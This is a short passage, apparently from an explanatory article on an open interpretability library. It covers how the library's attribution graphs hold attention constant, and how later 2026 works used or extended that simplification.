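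The library's graphs still hold attention constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which used the library, describes removing the softmax from the traced computation while keeping the OV matrices. It also limits each graph to the 7,500 most influential features. *DifFRACT* (2026) applied the same simplification to image-generation models. Kamath and colleagues have invited others to add attention to the open library.
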